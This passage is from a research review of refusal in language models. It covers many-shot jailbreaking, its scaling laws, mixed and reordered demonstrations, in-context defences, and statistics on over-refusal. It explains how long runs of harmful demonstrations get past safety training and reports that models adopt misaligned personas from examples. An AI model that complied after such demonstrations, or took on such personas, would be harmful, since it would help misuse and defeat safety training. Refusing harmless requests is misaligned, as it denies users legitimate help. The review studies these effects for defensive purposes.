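That case makes more sense if a model represents "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for both signals in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. When a model answered a harmful instruction,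 the activations tended to group with those for other harmful instructions at the earlier position and with those for accepted instructions at the later one.

The researchers then changed the signals. They gave a model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

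This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because a refusal might also begin with "No". When a reader raised a related point under the paper's LessWrong post, a co-author replied that the refusal direction may simply make the model produce words of refusal, and that it remains an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposes training that ties them together.

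If the signals are separate, a larger model could refuse more because it develops a stronger harmfulness signal as the sentences add up, or because it needs less of that signal before refusing. Measuring both signals in the 4B and 27B Gemmas at each length would help distinguish these explanations. The answer might also depend on the subject of the request. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent, so an average over 520 mixed requests could hide different patterns.

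*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless instructions which a model refused were closer to the other harmless ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of Llama-3-8B and two other models. The classifiers did this well, but when tested on harmless prompts of the kind that models often refuse, they labelled them harmful.

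The choice of token probably explains the disagreement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took activations from the last token of the input. If the input included the formatting tokens, its last token is where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal, so the classifiers may have learned to predict refusal rather than harm. Either way, activations that resemble those for harmful prompts don't prove the model has detected harm.

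Zhang, Chen and colleagues also converted the activations for these borderline prompts into words, layer by layer, and found words of agreement such as "sure" alongside words of refusal such as "unfortunately". This resembles the mixed meaning that Yona and colleagues propose, but here the model can still refuse, so a mixed signal isn't always too weak to cause a refusal.

### Could the prompt simply look odd?

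Without a test of harmless disguised requests, it remains possible that models simply refuse strange prompts, and that each further sentence makes a prompt stranger. Larger models are better at predicting ordinary text, so they might also react more strongly to text that is out of the ordinary. (Sheer length is another possible cause.)

The experiments with single words are some evidence against strangeness as the cause. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added one of the ten words that moved its activations furthest towards refusal. The model then refused 37 percentage points more often than it did with neutral words that were just as out of place. The increase therefore depended on which word was added, not just on how odd it was.

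Another test added harmful words to requests and kept only the cases in which the model, asked in a separate chat, could identify the word that didn't belong. Refusals rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on where the word was. The size of the rise had little or no relation to the model's confidence in identifying the word, but confidence was above 90% in all of these cases, so there was little variation to compare.

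One odd word is still very different from 28 odd sentences. The closest example is in the appendix to Yona and colleagues' paper, where ChatGPT read fifteen odd sentences about a harmless subject and then answered the disguised request without refusing. That is only one case, and ChatGPT is not a Gemma model.

These results do, however, support a different rival explanation, that a model might refuse after 28 sentences because so much of the prompt sounds dangerous, without working out what the disguised word means. Sentences about a dangerous subject contain other alarming words even when the main one is disguised, and each added sentence brings more. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training teaches models to associate refusal with many features of the wording in harmful training prompts, including features that are harmless in themselves. Zhang, Zandsalimy and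 Sushmita's results make this explanation quite plausible, since one irrelevant harmful word raised refusal in all eight of their models, by 10 to 49 points.

This rival explanation accounts less well for the differences between model sizes. Small models react to alarming words too, yet the small Gemmas in the experiment kept answering literally as those words piled up. The small models may react less strongly, but nobody has measured this for Gemma 3.

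Besides the harmless disguised requests, another test could help separate the explanations. Researchers would keep the sentences about a dangerous subject but follow them with an unrelated, plainly harmless request. If refusals rose, that would suggest the alarming words were responsible. The threshold account predicts little change, because under that account refusal depends on evidence that the request itself is harmful.

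## When do more examples make a model refuse less?

Unlike context sentences, demonstrations show how an assistant behaves. When they show it consistently answering harmful requests, most models refuse less as the number of demonstrations grows. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with up to 256 demonstrations and found that larger models tended to be more susceptible, which appears to be the opposite of the Gemma result.

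### What the 2024 experiments measured

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, all of which newer models have since replaced. Some of their tests used requests for help with things like weapons or disinformation, and only these tests measure refusal in the usual sense. Others used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions that followed demonstrations of an assistant insulting the user.

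Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to give harmful answers. For harmful requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. For personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour.

Part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 demonstrations, many-shot jailbreaking had a 31% success rate on Claude 2.0. The best attack tested in the HarmBench paper reached 2% on the same model.

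Besides counting harmful replies, Anil and colleagues measured how likely a model was to produce a particular harmful reply chosen in advance. They expressed this as a negative log-probability, which is about 2.3 for a 10% chance, about 0.7 for a 50% chance and 0 for certainty. This measure can detect a change even when harmful replies are too rare to turn up in a sample. But it isn't a refusal rate, because if a model gives the chosen reply a 10% chance, the other 90% could be refusals or harmful answers in different words.

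### The power law

The average negative log-probability fell along a regular curve as the number of demonstrations increased. If n is the number of demonstrations and L is the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply,

L = C × n^(−α) + K

This is a power law, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes when K is 0. The line's intercept depends on C, which reflects how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start. Its slope depends on α, which measures how quickly the model learns from the demonstrations. L approaches K as n grows, so a positive K limits how likely the harmful reply can become.

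The following invented numbers show the chance of a harmful reply for two models that start at the same point, with K = 0.

| Demonstrations | Slower learner (C = 8, α = 0.4) | Faster learner (C = 8, α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 3% | 10% |
| 64 | 22% | 52% |
| 256 | 42% | 75% |

With a single demonstration, the two models are indistinguishable, but the faster learner reaches a 50% chance after about 59 demonstrations, while the slower one needs about 453.

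Suppose a developer trains the faster learner to be safer. If the training doubles C, the model reaches 50% after 187 demonstrations instead of 59. If it halves α, the model needs about 3,500. If it raises K to 0.7, the chance stays just below 50% however long the prompt is. Raising C only increases the number of demonstrations needed, although that may be enough if the model can't accept a prompt that long.

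Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering general-knowledge questions. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers might struggle to prevent the jailbreak without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples. They also showed how such a law could arise in a simplified model where one component averages information from all the demonstrations. The average gets less noisy with more demonstrations, and the expected success rate approaches its limit at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They left open whether real models work this way.

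### Were larger models more susceptible?

The researchers compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies. The larger models had larger values of α and tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of a harmful reply.

The published chart labels model sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so we can't tell how much larger a model has to be before the difference matters. It shows the probability of harmful replies rather than the number of refusals.

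However, an appendix to the same paper suggests that larger models may learn only some behaviours faster from examples. It fits a different formula to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, in which α is the same at every size and only the level that the curve approaches depends on size. This formula fitted two benchmarks of factual questions and school mathematics well, but it failed on the psychopathy questions.

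### Demonstrations as evidence

A Bayesian account, in which the model updates probabilities in the light of evidence, explains why a model would follow the demonstrations. Its initial training includes text by careful people and by people who will answer anything. Safety training then makes the model assign a higher probability to the assistant being careful. A reckless assistant is much more likely than a careful one to answer a harmful request, so each demonstration in which the assistant does so raises the probability the model assigns to the assistant being reckless.

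Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. For two possible behaviours, the expected probability that the next reply matches the demonstrations is

p = [ρ₊ × P₊^(En+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(En+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(En) + ρ₋ × P₋^(En)]

ρ₊ is the model's initial probability (its prior) that the demonstrated behaviour is right, and ρ₋ is its prior for the alternative. P₊ is the probability of a harmful reply under the demonstrated behaviour, and P₋ is the same probability under the alternative. E measures how much the model learns from each demonstration, and n is again the number of demonstrations.

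Suppose a reckless assistant gives the harmful reply 90% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. The model's prior for the reckless assistant is 0.1%, and E is 0.1. The chance of a harmful reply is then about 1% with no demonstrations, 8% with 10, 80% with 20 and 90% with 30. The model assigns the two assistants equal probability after about 15 demonstrations. This takes about 26 demonstrations if safety training makes the prior a hundred times smaller, or about 8 if E doubles instead.

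A short test can mislead, because someone who stopped at 10 demonstrations would see a small effect and miss the steep rise that follows.

Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, close to 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a third, S-shaped formula. On small models trained on artificial data, it was the best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%. Because other formulas fit equally well, they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

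Bigelow and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about five unwelcome personalities. Their version of the formula gives each further demonstration less weight. Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off, all within 128 demonstrations. The formula's predictions for conditions they had not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning lowered the model's prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations both versions assigned a probability close to 1 that the prompt called for unsafe behaviour.

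Their experiments on artificial data suggest a second reason why size might matter. When models were fine-tuned to favour one pattern over others, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. A large model could therefore be more susceptible both because it learns faster from the prompt and because the same amount of safety training changes it less. The largest of these models had only 114 million parameters, though, so the result may not hold for a 70B Llama.

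### Why the same ability can lead to a refusal

In many-shot jailbreaking, the final request is usually in plain language. A model that refuses this request without demonstrations can already tell it is harmful, so the demonstrations add little information about what the user wants. Instead, they provide evidence about how this particular assistant behaves.

By contrast, the context sentences in the experiment by Yona and colleagues reveal what the request means without showing anything about the assistant. If the threshold account in the previous section is right, a model that learns quickly from these sentences will refuse sooner.

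So a higher E in larger models could explain both results, because they would need fewer harmful demonstrations before they comply and fewer context sentences before they refuse. Neither result would then show that larger models are more or less cautious. Running both experiments on the same Gemma models would test this explanation. If it is right, the models that comply after the fewest demonstrations should also refuse disguised requests after the fewest context sentences.

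Claude 2.0 seems to have been able to treat harmful demonstrations as a reason for suspicion when warned about them. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after prompts with 205 harmful demonstrations, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. For requests involving deception, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Since the demonstrations were still in the prompt, the model could resist them but mostly didn't without the warning. The researchers did not measure whether such warnings also make a model refuse harmless requests.

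Giving a model more time to reason can have a similar effect. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of experiments, the models had to solve mathematics problems while ignoring a marked passage full of examples with wrong answers. As the models reasoned for longer, the examples misled them less often, and in many cases almost never.

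In some settings, a little extra reasoning at first made the attacks more successful. Zaremba and colleagues link this to the idea that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow what the attacker wants. A model may become more vulnerable when it can follow the examples, then less vulnerable when it can also apply its rules to them. The larger Gemmas showed a similar pattern, first giving harmful answers and then refusing. But the mathematics tasks had an unambiguous rule. For requests where people disagree about what counts as misuse, the researchers used a different kind of attack, and extra reasoning did not reliably stop it.

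### When the curve levels off

Some models keep refusing even when the prompt contains harmful examples. In the workshop paper *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested harmful demonstrations on Vicuna-7B, Starling-7B and several Llama models. Vicuna and Starling gave harmful answers, but the Llama models did not.

The probability of harmful replies from the Llama models rose as the researchers added examples, then levelled off, and Xhonneux and colleagues judged the models safe even with very many examples. This plateau corresponds to a K well above 0 in the power law. Vicuna is itself a Llama model that other researchers retrained for chat, so differences in safety training are a likelier cause than the models' basic design.

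This result is a good reason not to assume that the power law holds beyond the measured range. A steadily falling curve can flatten after the last measured point, and a small but positive K is hard to detect until the curve gets close to it. The result also doesn't mean that every Llama model levels off at a safe point, since Arora and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations still worked on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

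Newer models don't necessarily keep refusing through more examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 complied in none of 50 trials without harmful examples and in 94% of trials with five. Five examples is far fewer than the 128 or more used in the early experiments, but the 2026 attack differs from plain many-shot jailbreaking, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become less resistant.

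### Training against long runs of harmful demonstrations

A developer can train a model on the attack itself, by showing it long runs of harmful demonstrations followed by a safe reply. Anil and colleagues trained on runs of up to ten demonstrations and tested on runs of up to 30. After training, harmful replies were less likely when the prompt had few demonstrations, but adding more still made them more likely, at about the same rate as before. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same pattern, as did ordinary safety training.

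Meta trained Llama 3 in a similar way and credits that training with neutralising 256-shot attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the training had little or no effect on over-refusal and most measures of helpfulness. But Meta published many-shot results only for the 405B model, on an internal benchmark that outsiders can't reproduce. It also didn't test harmless requests after long runs of harmful demonstrations, where this training would be most likely to cause over-refusal.

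Independent results for the 8B model are less favourable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that the released Llama-3.1-8B gave inappropriate replies to about 45%, 29% and 22% of the requests in three harmful sets, and insulted the user 96% of the time after demonstrations of insults. These figures are for the longest runs tested, which had 48 demonstrations for most sets and 28 for one. The difference between these results and Meta's account could come from model size or from the design of the test. Meta's final request was unrelated to the demonstrations before it, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery drew both from the same set.

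Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some contained 8 to 65 harmful or insulting demonstrations followed by a proper reply. Others were ordinary conversations, or number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. After training, the model replied inappropriately 1% to 4% of the time on all four sets.

They also tested a defence that doesn't change the model. The company running a model can strip out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that an invented dialogue looks less like a real one. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning with this defence in place. A negative slope means harmful replies become more likely as demonstrations are added, and a positive slope means they become less likely. A higher intercept means they are less likely to begin with.

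| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Training made the slope less negative on every set and reversed its sign on three, although the reversal on set 3 is too small to be sure of. The intercept rose on two sets and barely changed on the others. Anil and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Ackerman and Panickssery think the results differ because their training data included dialogues with altered markers. Their training runs were also several times longer, which may have mattered as much.

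The positive slopes mean that a long run of harmful answers can make a model less likely to give another. The model seems to have learned to treat the run as a sign of an attack. Training can therefore change whether the same demonstrations make a harmful answer more or less likely, as well as how strongly the model resists them at the start.

Fine-tuning had modest side effects. The fine-tuned model refused harmless requests that look harmful less often than the original did, and it learned a new task from examples just as well. Its scores on a standard test of conversation did not differ significantly from the original's. But in long harmless chats, two AI judges comparing pairs of replies preferred the original model's reply in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The drawback was mainly one of style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

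The main limit is prompt length, since the researchers ran the model with prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. On set 1, where the slope was still negative, they estimated that harmful answers would start to appear at around 256 demonstrations. They also suspect that stripping the markers helped partly because an 8B model struggles to follow a dialogue with unfamiliar markers. A larger model might follow such a dialogue easily, so this defence could weaken as models grow.

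### When harmful examples affect unrelated questions

Demonstrations can also change how a model answers questions it has no reason to refuse. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad behaviour in one narrow domain, then asked them harmless questions about other topics. Some replies were misaligned, meaning they went against the values developers try to train into a model.

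With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of replies were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. Misaligned replies appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent the effect.

This supports the size result from the Claude 2.0 family with newer models from other developers. It doesn't measure refusal, because a model should answer a harmless question. Larger models also seem to pick up more from bad examples when there is no harmful request to recognise, so being better at detecting malicious requests would be of little help.

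Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. They tested this by telling models which to put first. Misaligned replies became rarer when the instruction favoured safety and more common when it favoured the context. Both results fit their explanation, but the test is not very demanding, because an instruction to put safety first would probably reduce bad replies whatever had caused them. The increase under the other instruction is better evidence, since it suggests that the models had been holding back from following the pattern in the examples.

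The examples don't have to be harmful. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as being born in Austria near the German border. After five to ten of these, the model began to identify itself as Hitler. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

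The switch followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues described, with an even chance at about six facts. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names essentially didn't change the model's personality, even with 90 examples. The Bayesian account can explain the difference, because facts about one man's life all point to a character the model learned well in training, while a list of birds doesn't suggest anyone in particular.

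A reader who tried to repeat part of the experiment found that the model's output sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's biography. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that the effect is largely role-play, in which the model infers which character the user wants and plays it. If harmful demonstrations work similarly, a model could comply because it has inferred what the user wants.

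## How much depends on what the examples show and in what order?

In many-shot jailbreaking, every demonstration pushes the model toward compliance. Ordinary prompts are more mixed. A user might ask a dozen harmless questions before a harmful one, and a developer might add a few refusals as a precaution. Dai and Patel studied one kind of mixture by separately varying the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations, with the assistant complying in both.

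### Three hypotheses about mixed demonstrations

Let N_h be the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. The hypotheses differ in which of these numbers predicts whether the model complies with a harmful request.

- Total count: only N_h + N_b matters, so the two kinds are interchangeable.
- Harmful count: only N_h matters, so harmless demonstrations have no effect.
- Joint count: both numbers matter. Harmless demonstrations could raise compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

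The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B on 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Each model received every request twice, with different randomly drawn demonstrations each time, giving 2,808 replies per condition. A classifier identified the refusals. With no demonstrations, GPT-OSS complied with 10.3% of the requests, OLMo with 15.7%, Gemma with 22.4% and Llama with 33.8%.

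The researchers tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations and varying the harmful share from none to all in steps of a quarter. If only the total mattered, compliance would stay the same as the harmful share changed. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, it generally rose with the harmful share. A chi-squared test, which checks whether groups differ by more than chance would produce, rejected the hypothesis at every total.

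GPT-OSS hardly changed. The test rejected the hypothesis for this model at four of the six totals, but at none when the harmless demonstrations were safe rewrites of the harmful ones. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful from harmless demonstrations. The evidence for GPT-OSS is weak because it mostly ignores demonstrations, which makes it hard to see which ones it would follow.

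The other three models behaved similarly whether the harmless requests came from general chat, a set of safe requests that look harmful, or the rewrites. They seem to respond to whether the assistant is helping with something harmful, not just to the topic or wording of the demonstrations.

### How harmless demonstrations change the odds

The next test fixed N_h at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless demonstrations. If only harmful demonstrations mattered, this would change nothing. The researchers fitted the formula

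logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where P is the probability of compliance and logit P is its log-odds. A negative β₂ means dilution, a positive one means amplification, and a value near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis. The last two columns of the table apply each coefficient to a prompt that goes from 0 to 127 harmless demonstrations.

| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by | Compliance, starting from 50% |
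|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.42 | 30% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.94 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.17 | 54% |

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, so these calculations assume a natural logarithm, the convention for this kind of regression. For Llama, the odds of compliance are multiplied by e^(−0.178 × ln 128), or about 0.42. A starting compliance rate of 50% means odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.42 and the new rate is 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30%.

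The first few harmless demonstrations account for much of the effect. Each doubling of N_b + 1 cuts Llama's odds of compliance by about 12%, so going from 0 to 7 demonstrations lowers the odds by the same proportion as going from 15 to 127. Harmless demonstrations make little practical difference for GPT-OSS, which starts from a low compliance rate. If it complied 10% of the time, 127 harmless demonstrations would raise that to about 11.5%.

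For Llama and Gemma, Dai and Patel favour the idea that harmless demonstrations reinforce the model's usual character. A few harmful answers among many ordinary ones may also look like exceptions, making them weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, which might affect refusal by itself, but OLMo and GPT-OSS received longer prompts too and did not refuse noticeably more.

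### When the two kinds cancel out

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, use a Bayesian account like the one for many-shot jailbreaking, but with evidence on both sides:

log-odds of harmful behaviour = L₀ + n × (rα − (1 − r)β)

L₀ is the starting point set by training, n is the number of demonstrations, and r is the share of them that are harmful. A harmful demonstration adds α on average, and a safe one subtracts β. These effects cancel when r = β / (α + β). If r is lower than this, adding more demonstrations in the same proportions makes the model safer.

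The researchers tested seven models that accept both images and text. With two harmful and six safe demonstrations, the attack success rate was always within about six points of its level with no demonstrations. In the formula, one harmful demonstration counted about as much as three safe ones. But the safe demonstrations seem to have included refusals, so the ratio may not apply to harmless questions with helpful answers.

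In Dai and Patel's results, the share of harmful demonstrations needed to raise compliance above its level with no demonstrations differs between models. With 64 demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful, Llama complied 10.5 points less often than with no demonstrations, while Gemma complied roughly 30 points more often. When half were harmful, Llama complied 7 points more often than with no demonstrations. The threshold therefore lies between a quarter and a half for Llama and below a quarter for Gemma.

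These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the four models come from different developers and had different training. Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B are almost the same size, yet harmless demonstrations had a strong effect on one and none on the other. The 8B Llama behaved much more like the 31B Gemma than like OLMo.

The Qwen3-VL models in the image-and-text study are a better comparison, since they belong to one family. Raising the number of harmful examples among eight image demonstrations from two to eight increased attack success by a similar amount at every size, 29 points in the 2B model and about 31 points in the 4B, 8B and 30B models. The larger models had lower attack success both before and after the increase.

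### What preference optimisation changes

OLMo's developer publishes versions of the model from different points in its training, so Dai and Patel could see when it stopped responding to harmless demonstrations. They compared three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example replies. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

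After the imitation stage, β₂, the coefficient for harmless demonstrations, was +0.092. Going from 0 to 127 of these demonstrations would raise compliance with harmful requests from 50% to about 61%, so the model partly generalized from answering harmless requests to answering harmful ones. After DPO, the coefficient was −0.011, which is not significantly different from zero. Reinforcement learning left the coefficient at −0.012 but reduced compliance overall.

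A plausible reason is that DPO compares good and bad replies, so the model can learn that being helpful differs from answering harmful requests. Imitation alone would teach this distinction less well. But this result comes from one model, and its DPO stage differs from the imitation stage in data as well as method. The result also doesn't explain why the coefficients for Llama and Gemma are clearly negative, when DPO only brought OLMo's to about zero.

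### Order and format

Reordering the same demonstrations can change their effect considerably. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five orders and found that the ones nearest the request generally had the most influence. Order alone changed compliance by about 13 points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma, but by only one or two in GPT-OSS.

This is a problem for the formula that adds up evidence, because it has no term for position. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the accumulated evidence matters, since they got the same pattern when they spread their demonstrations over several turns of a conversation. But they changed how they divided the demonstrations, not whether the harmful or the safe ones came last.

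Order also affects how to read the regression. In the main experiments, the harmless demonstrations came first, so adding more of them didn't move the harmful ones farther from the request. Distance therefore can't explain the dilution. Because the harmless demonstrations were the farthest from the request, the coefficients probably understate how much they would matter in a conversation where they came later.

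In a separate test, Dai and Patel began every reply in the demonstrations with the same phrase and checked whether the models copied it. Llama copied a neutral phrase in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied any phrase when it refused, but it copied a phrase of agreement in 52.1% of the replies where it complied.

They conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model has learned from the demonstrations, whereas in Llama the format of the reply and whether the model complies are determined separately. The result fits that explanation, but it would also occur if Gemma had a stock refusal that it produced word for word. Distinguishing the two explanations would require looking at Gemma's activations.

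The phrase of agreement also raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Gemma may have treated the phrase as a sign of manipulation, or the phrase may have disrupted the way Gemma normally complies. Dai and Patel leave both possibilities open.

When at least half of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama began about half of its refusals with the phrase of agreement. A judge that checked only the opening words would count these refusals as compliance.

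### Using refusals as a defence

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposed in-context defence, which uses demonstrations of refusal to protect a model. The developer collects harmful requests, records the safe replies the model gives when it is not under attack, and puts these pairs before every user's request.

A few safety examples can be enough if they suit the attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) reports that four safety examples reduced the average attack success rate across Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral models to below 10%. A search system picks the examples from a database of up to 50,000. For two of the attacks, it found the right ones almost every time once the database held 8 to 16 examples written for that attack, so someone must have seen the attack before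 the examples could be written.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a single fixed refusal after the user's request instead of before it. They tested this against runs of 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations.

| Model | Attack success without the refusal | Highest attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peaks at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations | About 4.2% |
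| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises from 22.0% to 39.5% | About 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reaches 10.7% with 256 | About 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reaches 12.1% with 256 | About 2.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the rates without the defence. Its main results give 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen with 32 demonstrations, while its discussion of longer runs gives the same figures for 64 and 256 demonstrations. The rates with the defence are low in both places, so the error doesn't affect the main finding.

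The refusal's position in the prompt made a large difference. Attack success on Llama was 63.5% with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. The older in-context defence, with ten safety examples, only reduced the rate to 55.0%. The effect of position is the same bias towards recent demonstrations that Dai and Patel found, but here it helps the developer.

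Chen and colleagues explain the defence in terms of activations. As they added harmful demonstrations, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. They compare this shift to fine-tuning the model on harmful data and argue that the refusal pushes the activations back.

That last step can't be quite right. These models process text from left to right, so anything placed after the request can't change the activations already computed for it. The refusal must act later, where the model begins its reply. The comparison to fine-tuning also has a problem, because their formula averages the effects of the harmful demonstrations instead of adding them up, and an average would not by itself keep growing as demonstrations are added.

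The measurements are more persuasive than the theory, but low attack success doesn't prove that the models refused, especially since they read another request after the user's. Against two multi-turn attacks, success fell to 0.0% on all four models tested, in one case from 100%. The models might have refused every time, or they might sometimes have replied to the added example. A published refusal rate would show which happened. The models did still answer ordinary questions correctly. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems, for instance, fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

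### Refusal examples alongside written instructions

Many developers put safety instructions in the system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the conversation starts. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples help or hinder these instructions. One version of the instructions gave the model the role of a safe assistant, and the other gave it the task of answering safely. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests under six kinds of attack, with and without three demonstrations of refusal.

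| Model | Role only | Role and refusals | Task only | Task and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role instructions and weaken task instructions, but their results support the second claim better than the first. They report that role instructions with refusals gain an average of 2.2 points and task instructions with refusals lose an average of 8.7, but the first average leaves out the reasoning model and the second includes it. When all five models are included, role instructions lose 0.9 points. In their average across four sets of requests, role instructions also lose 0.9 points and task instructions lose 4.0, and the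 results vary widely.

They suggest that examples draw attention away from a task instruction but reinforce a role instruction by giving further evidence of what kind of assistant this is. But both instructions are a couple of sentences at the start of the prompt, so examples should draw attention away from either. They tested only one wording of each, so the difference might come from the wording rather than from the distinction between roles and tasks.

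Three examples of refusal, meant as a defence, made the reasoning model 13 to 16 points less safe with either instruction. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B lost only 2 points with the role instruction. Showing a model examples of refusal therefore doesn't always make it more likely to refuse, and the effect can depend on whether the model uses reasoning as well as on which model it is.

### Do added refusals make a model refuse too much?

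Chen and colleagues found that their single example caused little over-refusal. On two sets of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%, and Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. A defence that retrained the model raised Llama's rates to 28.0% and 17.0%. Like Meta with Llama 3, Chen and colleagues did not report results for harmless requests after a long run of harmful demonstrations.

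Results for the older in-context defence are less encouraging. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven defences on six open models, using harmful requests without an attack. With refusal demonstrations, three models accepted fewer of these requests and the other three accepted more. Most of the changes were small, and even the largest, from 28% to 35% in Mistral, could be due to chance because there were only about 200 requests.

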